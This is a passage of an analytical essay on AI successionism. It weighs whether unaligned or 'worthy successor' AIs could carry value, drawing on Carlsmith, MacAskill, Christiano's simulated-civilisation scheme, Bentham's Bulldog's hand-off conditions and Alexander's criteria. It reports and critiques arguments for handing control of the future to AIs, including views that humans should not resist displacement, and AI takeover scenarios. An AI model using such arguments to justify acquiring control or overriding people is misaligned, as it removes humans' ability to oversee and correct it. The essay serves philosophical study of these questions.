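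Greenblatt draws a more radical conclusion from Barnett's premises, although he doesn't accept them. If humans and unaligned AIs would both leave nearly all possible value unrealised, he would be very excited about a campaign to persuade humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully built AI successor. The successor would have moral views that people could agree were reasonable without knowing what position they would occupy. The selfishness that makes this plan attractive would also make people reluctant to agree to it. But a population that wanted only a small, comfortable part of the universe might be willing to give the rest away.

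## Whether the argument also counts against human values

The impartial case uses value fragility to explain why an AI with almost the right goals could still waste the future. But people's goals differ too. If small differences ruin a future, most futures that other humans would build might look ruined to you, and keeping humans in control would gain you very little.

Robin Hanson came close to this objection when he complained that people who write about AI risk "other" the AIs. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith quotes Hanson's view that the prospect of very capable and very different AIs sets off a general fear of difference, which makes people want to control them. Hanson considers "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for this attitude. He also asks people who worry about AI what they expected of their other descendants, and whether they had hoped to control those descendants'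 values or win every conflict with them. Presumably they hadn't, yet few of them consider it a catastrophe to have human descendants.

Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible but shares some of the discomfort behind it. *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series* quotes him as saying that he is uneasy about trying to control the values of future humans, and that Hanson is right to connect this with controlling the values of AIs. His next essay, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), argues that the idea of fragility should make people even more uneasy.

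### Human paperclip maximisers

"Atheism" here means a kind of distrust. As Carlsmith reads him, Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature or intelligence to produce anything good, but he has some trust in human hearts. The deeper atheist doesn't trust human hearts either.

Carlsmith argues that two slightly different goals may rank the options people face today in the same way but rank the vastly larger range open to a superintelligence differently. The world that scores highest on one goal would then score no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing. This reasoning applies to any human or AI with enormous power and a goal slightly different from yours, and there is no obvious limit on how slight the difference can be.

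Carlsmith borrows an analogy from Scott Alexander to show how moral theories that agree in ordinary cases can diverge in extreme ones. Between two stations on San Francisco's railway, trains on every line follow the same route, but further on, one line turns off to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral theories agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor. Taken to extremes, though, following utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following a religious morality might mean having everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

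Some of these disagreements already exist. In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky treats the endless repetition of one perfect experience as a worthless future. Carlsmith has friends who would accept that future. If they still would after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each fill galaxies with something the other considered worthless. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even people with identical tastes can want different futures.

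The usual account of how an AI's goals go wrong also fits humans. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be messy tangles of drives, with eventual goals that depend on exactly how they resolve the conflicts among those drives. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Human minds are also tangles of drives, and reality doesn't correct their goals either.

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that you should trust only your present self, since a book you read tomorrow might change your values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

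This conclusion is so absurd that it suggests the fragility premise is too strong in this form. In the earlier example, two goods mattered equally, and an AI that gave one nine times as much weight as the other still achieved 60% of the best possible value. Many human disagreements are also about how to weigh things that both sides care about. Others, such as whether pleasure is the only good, are more like leaving something out.

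But anyone who weakens the premise for humans has to weaken it for AIs too. An AI that learned most human values and misweighted them slightly would then do fairly well. The impartial case needs value to be fragile enough that unaligned AIs would do badly, but not so fragile that humans whose values differ from one another's would too. That is plausible, since humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown that these similarities are enough.

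### Convergence on reflection

Perhaps people would agree if they knew more and thought for longer. How likely this is depends partly on whether moral realism is true. Moral realists believe that there are facts about what is valuable that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny this. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith used "anti-realism" mainly to mean the prediction that intelligent agents won't arrive at the same values just by getting smarter. People tend to expect advanced aliens to discover the same mathematics as humans, but improving a chess engine never gives it the goal of helping the meek. Carlsmith leaves open whether humans would converge on the same values.

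In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that human values would converge. They argue that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to future agreement, because people with very different values all favour health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of these, a hedonist will want to use spare resources for bliss, while someone who thinks welfare means getting what one wants will want to use them for something else.

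Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also hardly begun to reflect, and their values may move much further apart as they continue, just as two people who set out from the same spot must be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

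Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If anti-realism is true, only the preferences they happen to share could lead them to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on those preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

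Moral realism makes agreement more likely, because there is something to agree about. It also makes it more likely that people will dislike the right answer. They might come to believe it but not act on it, as many people fail to act on their beliefs about giving to charity. If moral beliefs do motivate people, they might avoid learning the answer. Both problems could affect AIs too. For example, an AI could know the moral truth and not care about it.

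Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities for what would happen under good conditions. Each has a different consequence for the impartial case.

| Who would converge | What you could expect from other humans | What you could expect from unaligned AIs | Effect on the impartial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Little, unless they already share your values | Little | Favours people who share your values over humans in general |
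| Humans with one another, but not AIs or aliens | A lot | Little | Strong |
| Many humans, AIs and aliens | A lot | A lot, if they reflect and act on the result | Much weaker |

The middle row would support the impartial case, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is less plausible than people assume. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to bring people to it, so something about the world itself would have to. Perhaps the arguments for the right view are much stronger than those for the alternatives, or having a good experience makes people believe that it is good. But either of these might lead AIs and aliens to the target as well.

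This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't defeat the case for alignment. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. The case for alignment needs only a large difference in value between the futures that humans and unaligned AIs would create. If other people's futures were worth 2% of the best by your standards and an unaligned AI's were worth 0.01%, you would have good reason to prefer the people, even though you and they had not converged on the same values. Also, an AI that seizes power to pursue a fixed goal is hardly reflecting under good conditions, so the last row may have little bearing on it.

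If the first row were certainly true, people would seem to have reason to seize as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that one person can't get much. In their illustrative figures, someone who started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would gain about a millionth of what total control would bring. They think a career spent improving the future for everyone could achieve more than that if the last row is true, so they recommend acting mostly as if it is.

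### Dividing the stars

People with conflicting goals can still share. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and doesn't care whether others starve. These people could all support building an AI that feeds everybody.

The gains could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority who want a pleasant, familiar kind of future and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the rest to the utilitarians, who would lose only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. Two groups can also pursue goods that satisfy both. If one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

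Trade works badly between people who each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Two believers who want to devote the universe to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill very roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people whose desires keep growing with their resources as in the whole population. Others in that group might want endless copies of themselves or shrines in their own honour. On that guess, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of the people competing for the distant galaxies, so an equal division would give them about 1% of those galaxies. They might also disagree about how to use their share.

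People could also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the suffering might outweigh much of the good that trade had made possible.

Unaligned AIs could join this kind of bargain, but only if they had something to gain. Yudkowsky expects them to be so powerful that humans would have nothing to offer. A paperclip maximiser would also be a poor trading partner, because it would try to take every star for itself. So trade gives an impartialist a reason to prefer control by many humans to an AI takeover. Realists can hope that somebody with the right view will own a share, and anti-realists can expect sharing to give people with values like theirs at least something.

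A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that if humans have different values, then ordinary population growth also adds agents who don't share ours and leaves each of us with a smaller fraction of the world's power. Yet the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. For the same reason, they doubted that 8 billion humans would be worse off living among 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability. They added that the details matter a lot, and that warlike AIs, or AIs that formed a natural coalition against humans, could be very bad for us.

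The commenter is right that different values don't make newcomers a threat. More people usually means more inventions and more trade, so a smaller share of resources can still provide a better life. But the number of stars is fixed. If 800 million people divided Bostrom's 6 × 10¹⁸ reachable stars equally, each would own 7.5 billion, and with 8 billion people each would own 750 million. Someone who wants a comfortable life wouldn't notice the difference, but someone who wants to fill as many stars as possible with good lives would lose nine-tenths of their share. Even that person would have no reason to mind if the newcomers used the stars equally well. So whether extra AIs are bad for an impartialist still depends on what the AIs want.

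### Tolerance in place of agreement

People have long lived alongside others whose values they dislike, mostly through norms of tolerance and without coming to share those values. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith asks what these norms imply for AI. He separates the fear that Clippy (the paperclip maximiser) will kill people and take their property from the fear that its values will shape the future and make the future worthless. Liberal societies firmly forbid killing and theft, but they have much less to say about someone who merely wants to use resources for something pointless.

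Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend most of their money on making paperclips and stacking them in their backyards. Their neighbours may think this is silly, but a liberal would no more interfere with them than with a stamp collector.

He then supposes that the sect is unusually clever and hard-working. It grows quickly, makes everyone else richer and becomes the most powerful group on Earth without cheating anyone. Everybody keeps a generous backyard, but most of the future's resources go towards paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that it would be like losing a race to settle empty land, not like being invaded, and wouldn't justify the same use of force.

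This reply does cover peaceful unaligned AIs, but not ones that kill or enslave others. Yudkowsky once proposed having a superintelligence do what all living humans would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that they would agree. Carlsmith asks why only humans should count. If people already shared the world with AIs whose interests mattered, leaving those AIs out because they aren't human would be speciesism, and a rule that left them out for having different values would exclude many people too. He is even open to tolerating AIs that aren't conscious.

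Tolerance limits what people may do to one another, but it doesn't make a galaxy of paperclips valuable. If the paperclip sect owned 99% of the stars, nearly all the value would be lost even though nobody had wronged anybody. Carlsmith accepts that niceness isn't enough, and that agents who care about things like joy and love must have enough power to keep those things in the world. A strict total utilitarian may reject the limits that tolerance sets. Carlsmith points out that such a utilitarian, like a paperclip maximiser, wants to fill the universe with one kind of thing, and that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

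### Why the best futures are a narrow target

MacAskill's main claim in the *Better Futures* series is that humans could avoid every disaster and still fall far short of the best feasible future. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and AI takeover. He also supposes that the future would be almost worthless if one happened, and 10% as good as the best feasible one if none did. Removing all the remaining risk would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising the 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing the risk. He thinks improving good futures is probably harder than preventing disasters, so he concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

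Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a toy model to show how the value of the future could be so low. The model treats a future's value as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth even half that much. Nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent, so the model illustrates the claim but provides little support for it.

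Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that some uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. As a hint of this, they mention a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If value also grows in proportion to resources, a future that misses the best use loses most of the value it could have had, and so does a paradise that stays inside the Milky Way.

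You might avoid this by holding that value has a ceiling, so that one flourishing solar system is already more than half as good as things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most views like this are demanding in another way. If good and bad things have separate but equally high ceilings, one star system full of misery is more than half as bad as things can get. A civilisation could then fill 10²² star systems with happy people, but if just one of them were full of misery instead, the future would be less than half as good as possible.

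They do find one relaxed view, which subtracts the bad things from the good before applying a ceiling and counts only the difference that humanity makes. On that view, however, good elsewhere could exactly offset a million galaxies of misery, and adding a single happy star system would turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

Low percentages can mislead readers about how such futures would feel to live in. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still be far better than today's world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

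Human control can still be worthwhile if the target is narrow. MacAskill once thought that a surviving future would achieve less than 1% of its potential, but he now expects 5% to 10%. His new estimate is at least as high as the value of about 5% for human control in the first case of the simple model, where human control was worth 25 times as much as AI control. A narrow target would remove this advantage only if unaligned AIs did about as well as humans, and MacAskill's figures assume that they would do much worse.

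He often writes as if there were one correct moral view, but says that an anti-realist can replace it with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. If there is one correct view, everyone is aiming at the same small target, and one person's discovery could help them all. But if the target is each person's own idealized preferences, it may differ from person to person, and hitting one person's target can mean missing everyone else's.

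### Handing over to AIs that reflect on morality

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) concludes that if humans are so unlikely to hit such a narrow target, perhaps AIs should aim for it instead. The post favours what Faggella calls a worthy successor. It argues that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and could make decisions quickly enough to cope with very fast technological change. Even if people had perfect advice, they might ignore the parts they found strange or inconvenient, just as many now ignore arguments about the suffering of wild animals.

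Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of future. The last column combines the guesses that a compromise is worth less than 10% of the best world and that an unguided world is worth less than 10% of a compromise.

| World | How it uses its resources | Value compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | According to the right values | 100% |
| Compromise | According to a bargain among reasonable moral views | Under 10% |
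| Unguided | According to no particular moral view, much as today | Under 1% |

A successful hand-off would lead to the optimal world if there are moral facts, because the AIs would discover and act on them. If there are none, the AIs would run a kind of parliament of the views people would hold after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a parliament with 50% total utilitarians, 30% who think there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% who think a new life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold. If humans kept control, the world would probably be unguided.

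These guesses are hard to reconcile with the example. If the parliament divided the galaxies in proportion to its seats, total utilitarians would get half of them, which would produce about half the best possible value unless the other groups used theirs to do harm. A compromise worth less than 10% makes more sense if the right view has few seats, or if people who seem to agree turn out to want different things.

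Bentham's Bulldog would make AIs meet six conditions before people hand over most important decisions.

| Condition | What people should look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, from their behaviour when they could get away with something or from close study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and a willingness to hold unusual views and to revise them |
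| No lock-in | Values that can still change in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Abilities that match the decisions they would make, and immense superiority to humans before they make most of them |
| Testing | A record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period of advising humans on bigger ones |

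The alignment condition rules out the AIs that the impartial case warns about. Bentham's Bulldog expects a misaligned AI to have alien values and thinks giving it the world would be extremely bad. Bentham's Bulldog also opposes letting profit-seeking AIs end up in control, since the values that spread most easily would then prevail, whether or not they were good. So the essay doesn't support successionists who would accept whatever AI comes next. Its ideal successor would start out aligned, because people would have asked it to pursue what is good, although it might later overrule them.

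The guesses would justify a risky hand-off only if the choice were between now and never. Assume that the guesses are at their upper limits and that a failed hand-off is worth nothing. If there are moral facts, a success is worth 1 and continued human control is worth 0.01, so handing over is better if its chance of success is above 1%. If there are no moral facts, a success is worth only 0.1 and human control is still worth 0.01, so the chance has to be above 10%. People who can wait and test the AIs further can do much better than accept such odds. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that any early hand-off should be reversible.

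The essay's explanation of why people would agree to give up power is also weak. If they ignore moral advice they find strange, they are unlikely to hand power to the AI that offers it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the world to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that people will have strong incentives to rely on more competent decision-makers. People could also keep the solar system and let the AIs decide about the distant stars, which few humans care about.

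That might satisfy people who want a good life near home, but not someone with firm views about the rest of the universe, especially an anti-realist, who has no reason to think an AI's conclusions are more correct than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that you have reason to pursue whatever you would want if you were wiser. But that supports deferring to an AI only if it works out what *you* would want, which may differ from person to person.

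Checking an AI's philosophical aptitude will be difficult too, because nobody has an answer key for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have surpassed them, and handing over only if the leading models from several companies agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its values. But Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, and they attribute this to overlapping training data. Several models could therefore agree because they had all learned the same mistake.

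## Which AIs would be good successors

Bentham's Bulldog recommends handing off to AIs that people have asked to pursue what is good. In a 2018 post, Christiano considered whether an AI that isn't trying to do what anybody wants might still be worth handing the universe to. He thought building one was a plausible plan B if alignment proved too hard. He guessed that the question of which AIs would qualify was the highest-impact one in moral philosophy at the time, because hardly anyone had studied it and people would need the answer before they built one.

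Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the AI's future has to be worth at least 90% as much as the future under an aligned AI. In the first case of the simple model, where humans direct 5% of their resources to creating value, the AI would have to direct about 4.5%. If forced to guess, Christiano would say that AIs with good preferences of their own could recover a quarter of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He was very unsure of this figure and thought that further reflection might move it to zero or above 90%.

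### Concern and control

Christiano worried that compassion for AIs would lead people to the wrong answer. Someone who argues that an AI's welfare matters may end up arguing, without noticing, that people should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

This mistake will be easier to make once companies can design AIs to win sympathy. He imagined a profit-seeking AI that is much better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He also saw the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that deserve better. He advised finding out what the AIs are actually like and treating them with compassion while that remains uncertain.

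How kindly people treat AIs can affect how much control people keep, though. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulated worker named Emma. If ten billion copies of her could each vote, they would outnumber all human voters.

Many people feel that they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants do. They grant that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad heir but don't believe that a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano thought this confidence came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to an automated PepsiCo was equally good. Children inherit human biology, including some capacity for empathy, and parents have long experience of how children turn out. Companies lack that inheritance. Laws and customers restrain them, but would no longer restrain an automated PepsiCo spreading between the stars. Christiano allowed that profit, or some garbled version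 of it, might be worth maximising for its own sake. He also said that neither comparison was remotely accurate, so we can't infer from either what an AI would want.

### A civilisation raised in a simulation

Christiano also disagreed with people in AI alignment who assumed that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His argument starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty who can do little for him in return, largely because he would want them to help him if their positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be as uneasy about Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri as about one country cheating another.

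An unaligned AI might be in the position of those aliens. In one sense humans have all the power over it, because they got here first and can decide never to build it. But if refusing means running a serious risk of extinction, or of building an AI that nobody would be happy with, a good cosmic citizen might prefer to step aside. Christiano would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity. Real AIs don't, so he described one that would:

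1. Simulate the Earth.
2. Wait, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation of intelligent creatures.
3. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, show it the real world and hand it the keys.

The simulated creatures are the AI. They might think a thousand times faster than people, so they would soon overtake their makers. Living in computers would protect them from ecological disaster. They would also find alignment easier, because the AIs they built wouldn't think much faster than they did. One reader objected that this would only produce more beings who were basically human, which people could also do by uploading minds and having more children. Christiano compared the result to efficient brain uploading. But the plan depends on fast minds that can handle the next AI safely, and having more children wouldn't supply them.

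If every civilisation followed the plan, each would give up its own world, and its counterparts in some alien simulation would receive another. Christiano thought this exchange would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% chance of extinction. However, selfish civilisations could exploit it by keeping their own worlds and taking new ones as well. He therefore proposed that the simulators release only civilisations that were themselves willing to hand over control rather than risk extinction. If one civilisation in ten qualified, the simulators would have to run about ten to find one, so the plan would need ten times the resources.

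For the test to be realistic, the creatures would have to believe they had evolved naturally, so the simulators would give them a convincing fossil record and sky. Christiano doubted it would matter much if their planets were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the simulators tilted the odds in favour of life to save time. He called the whole scheme hideously intractable and completely insane. It would also be cruel, because rerunning evolution means rerunning hunger, disease and predation for as long as it takes. An impartialist has to count that suffering, even if it is small compared with the value of settling the stars.

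Christiano thought that self-interest might favour the scheme as well, because you could already be inside such a simulation, with someone watching to see how you treat the creatures in yours. A rough calculation, which isn't his, shows how much this could matter. Let s be the probability that you are inside, and let g be the value to you of a future run by the civilisation you release, where your own aligned future is worth 1. If you are outside, handing over is worth g and the gamble is worth 0.9. If you are inside, being willing to hand over gets your own civilisation released, which counts as 1. Refusing leaves you in a simulation that somebody will switch off, which counts as 0. Handing over is better if

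(1 − s)g + s > 0.9(1 − s), which means g > 0.9 − s/(1 − s)

| Probability that you are inside (s) | Value the other civilisation must exceed (g) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 |

If s is above about 47%, you should hand over even to a civilisation whose future is worthless to you. This depends on the simulators being able to tell real kindness from an act. If they can't, a kind civilisation is no more likely to get out than a mean one, and the threshold returns to 0.9 whatever s is.

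One commenter wondered whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice, once as a reason to care about aliens and again as a reason to cooperate with them. Christiano replied that the golden rule felt more basic to him than the distinction between values and decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, he said, he would treat the intuition as weaker evidence about what he values.

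### Releasing those who would release others

A civilisation can be too trusting to make a good successor. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if a civilisation would hand control to whatever civilisation it finds in its own simulation, releasing it is no better than releasing one at random. The commenter proposed a stricter test, under which a civilisation is released only if it would apply the same test to its own candidates.

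The commenter pictured civilisations as points in a network, each with some chance of passing control to each of the others. A chain of handovers ends when somebody aligns an AI and keeps control, or goes extinct. Suppose that a good civilisation hands over with probability h and otherwise uses the stars well. Suppose also that its test picks another good civilisation with probability a, and that one bad choice ruins everything. The probability W that the chain ends well is then

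W = (1 − h) + haW, so W = (1 − h)/(1 − ha)

If the test is right 95% of the time, W is 0.95 when civilisations hand over half the time and 0.69 when they hand over 90% of the time. If they always hand over, W is zero, because the handovers never end and each one is another chance to choose badly. The scheme can pass the alignment problem to a successor better placed to solve it, but someone in the chain still has to solve it.

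The test is also circular. A civilisation passes if it would apply the test, and applying the test means finding out who else would apply it. Christiano suggested releasing a civilisation with whatever probability it would run the same scheme. If two civilisations are exactly alike, this rule only sets the probability equal to itself, so they could follow it by always releasing each other or by never doing so. The commenter thought a formal definition was probably possible but would take some machinery. Christiano didn't think people would need one, because they could watch the creatures build their AI and see whether they were doing something of this kind.

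But a perfect simulation of a civilisation, including every simulation it runs, uses less computing power than the simulators have, so simulators who insisted on watching the whole process could only hand control to civilisations smaller than their own. To hand control to a larger one, they would have to stop the simulation early and predict the rest. The commenter thought this prediction would be about as hard as alignment, since anyone who could predict an alien society that well could probably use the same skill to align AIs produced by simulated evolution.

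Christiano was more hopeful. The simulators could rerun evolution, put individuals and groups in many different situations, and ask some of the aliens to explain how their leaders would decide. They could also fake the results of enormous computations, because simulating a person who believes they have seen such a result takes little more computation than simulating the person. He imagined predicting what the modern human world would do without ever running more than 100,000 people at once. His reply suggests that prediction is easier than its critics feared, but it wouldn't help with aliens who had worked out that they were in a test.

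Even an accurate test would measure only willingness to cooperate. A civilisation devoted to making paperclips might pass, because it would gain so much by getting out of the simulation. Another commenter therefore distinguished directly good successors, which would do good things with the part of the universe they took over, from indirectly good ones. Handing over to an indirectly good successor "causes" an aligned AI to get control somewhere else, perhaps too far away for any signal to reach. Christiano leaned weakly towards caring more about the indirect kind. An impartialist who doubts that decisions can be linked in this way is left with the direct kind, and has to ask what the released civilisation would do with its part of the universe.

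### When a good successor counts as aligned

One reader thought the post rested on a confusion. If you would gladly hand the universe to a simulated civilisation, this is presumably because you expect its values to be somewhat like yours. The reader concluded that an unaligned AI is morally valuable when it is in fact aligned, whether by design or by luck.

A second reader answered that Christiano uses "aligned" only to describe what an AI is trying to do. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its user likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the user prefers oranges. The first reader agreed that this explained the title but thought the AI's moral worth would still depend on what it actually did.

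The charge is correct if "aligned" means having good goals, but people would still need to know how far an AI's values can differ from theirs before its future stops being good. One commenter suggested asking whether you could imagine wanting what the AI wants if you changed only inessential facts about yourself. You might well imagine enjoying music in scales that no human can hear, but it is harder to imagine wanting a galaxy of paperclips without becoming a different person. The commenter admitted having no good account of which facts are essential, and two people with different accounts would accept different successors.

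### Alexander's conditions

In Astral Codex Ten in 2024, Alexander gave a more concrete list of what he hoped Page and other enthusiasts were thinking about. He would want a successor to be conscious, consist of distinct individuals, have art and curiosity, and not take over by force.

He said consciousness sounds fuzzy and mystical, but thought that erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. He hoped that anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be at least as conscious as they are, but recognized that only a small subset of useful ways to process information might involve any experience. He noted that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them.

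Alexander thought that current AI was on track to consist of many individuals, since millions of copies of a model such as GPT can run at once. He was less sure that the copies would form a society, because together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. A hedonist has no obvious reason to care whether AIs are separate individuals, because a given amount of pleasure counts the same in one vast mind as in a billion small ones. The condition makes more sense to someone who values friendship or love, since both require at least two individuals.

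Some kinds of curiosity would appear in almost any AI, even a paperclip maximiser. Art may be different. Alexander suspects that much of it comes from the wish to impress others, and that music is a side effect of how human brains work. An AI ruthlessly optimised for one goal could easily lack both art and music. But a cosmopolitan needn't mind a galaxy without music, just as they needn't mind one without humour, so art seems more a hopeful sign than a requirement for a good successor.

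Some people expect to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander thought this wouldn't happen by default, and he was more confident about that than about anything else on his list. He compared it to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could already do but nobody wants. He argued that connecting a brain to a calculator is hardly better than holding the calculator, while a real merger would mean rewiring the brain until it was unclear whose brain it was. He also expected AIs to outgrow their human halves, as happened in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing.

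The condition about force differs from the others because it rests on humanity's rights, not on what the successors would do with the Earth afterwards. In his example of the murderous alien fleet, he would defend humanity even if the aliens met every other condition. He could still object if they were going to fill the Earth with people happier than any human.

For an impartialist who adds up welfare, the answer depends almost entirely on what the aliens would do, and the Earth's fate is a small part of the total. If the aliens already hold the rest of the galaxy and will keep it, defeating them saves eight billion people but hardly changes that total. If defeating them would leave humans free to settle the stars, the impartialist has to compare how the two civilisations would use them, and might side with the aliens. Rights give Alexander a firm answer in both cases, but much less to say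 about a successor that harms nobody, waits for humans to die out and then fills the galaxy with paperclips. His other conditions rule that successor out, so he needs them as well as rights.

### Why some people want a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec saw the replacement of humans by machines as the next stage of evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article, quotes him as writing that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". Humans would build AIs that took over, and he welcomed these AIs as "the children of our minds". Christiano distrusted this comparison with children. It assumes that the machines will take after their makers in the ways that matter, which is the point in dispute.

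The same article quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines might displace people from existence, and that people should not resist. If succession were inevitable, resisting it would be pointless, but succession could still be a disaster. Its inevitability also wouldn't make every AI an equally good successor, just as the certainty of death doesn't make all ways of dying equally good.

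Sutton gave a better reason in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He said biological extinction wasn't the point, because humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". An impartialist can agree with all of this, but it doesn't show that the AIs that displaced people would carry those things on. Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Sutton and Page wanted to play dice with humanity's future, which he thought should be a crime.

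The philosopher Eric Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* that developing intelligent machines and then ushering in our own extinction would be the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth. But if the reason is human cruelty to animals, human extinction would end that cruelty even if nobody built the machines, so a case for successors has to show that they would add something.

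Dan Faggella, who hosted the New York symposium, has done more than anyone to develop such a case. He interviews researchers and philosophers about worthy successors on his podcast, in a series that explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according to the notes for The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*. When he appeared on London Futurists, the topics included how to judge whether a coming superintelligence is worthy, and whether and on what conditions humanity should create an AI with godlike powers. By contrast, some of the "cheerful apocalyptics" Landymore describes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* want humanity to create AI life at all costs, even if it eliminates us.

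Faggella thinks a successor should have more "potentia", a Latin word for power that he uses, roughly, for the whole range of abilities by which living things survive and act. Eyesight and language are examples, and a posthuman mind might have others that no human can imagine. In his view, human abilities are a small part of what life could do, and protecting them forever would be a mistake. He mocks the hope of keeping humans in charge as a fantasy of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

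An impartialist can accept some of this. Greater abilities could make richer lives possible, and a civilisation that can't survive can't do anyone much good. But a successful paperclip maximiser would also have great abilities. It would need to survive, invent and adapt across billions of years, and it might develop extraordinary new powers. Unless potentia also covers whether anyone's life goes well, it measures a successor's abilities without measuring the value of what the successor does with them.

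Carlsmith gave Faggella a different answer on the podcast The Trajectory. According to the episode notes, Carlsmith's worthy successor is a civilisation guided toward greater wisdom, rather than a single entity. He treats AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and stay truer to what is good. A successor of this kind could grow out of humanity without anyone having to decide, at one moment, that a machine deserved to take over.

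### Measures that fail when maximised

When asked what they want more of, successionists often answer "complexity", because brains and societies are complex. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a 2026 essay from the blog No Set Gauge, takes such answers literally and examines what would score highest by those standards.

One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A picture of a chessboard has low complexity because a few instructions can draw it. Random noise has nearly the highest complexity possible, because no program can do much better than list every dot. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of those strings. A galaxy arranged by coin tosses would therefore almost certainly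 be close to the most complex galaxy possible.

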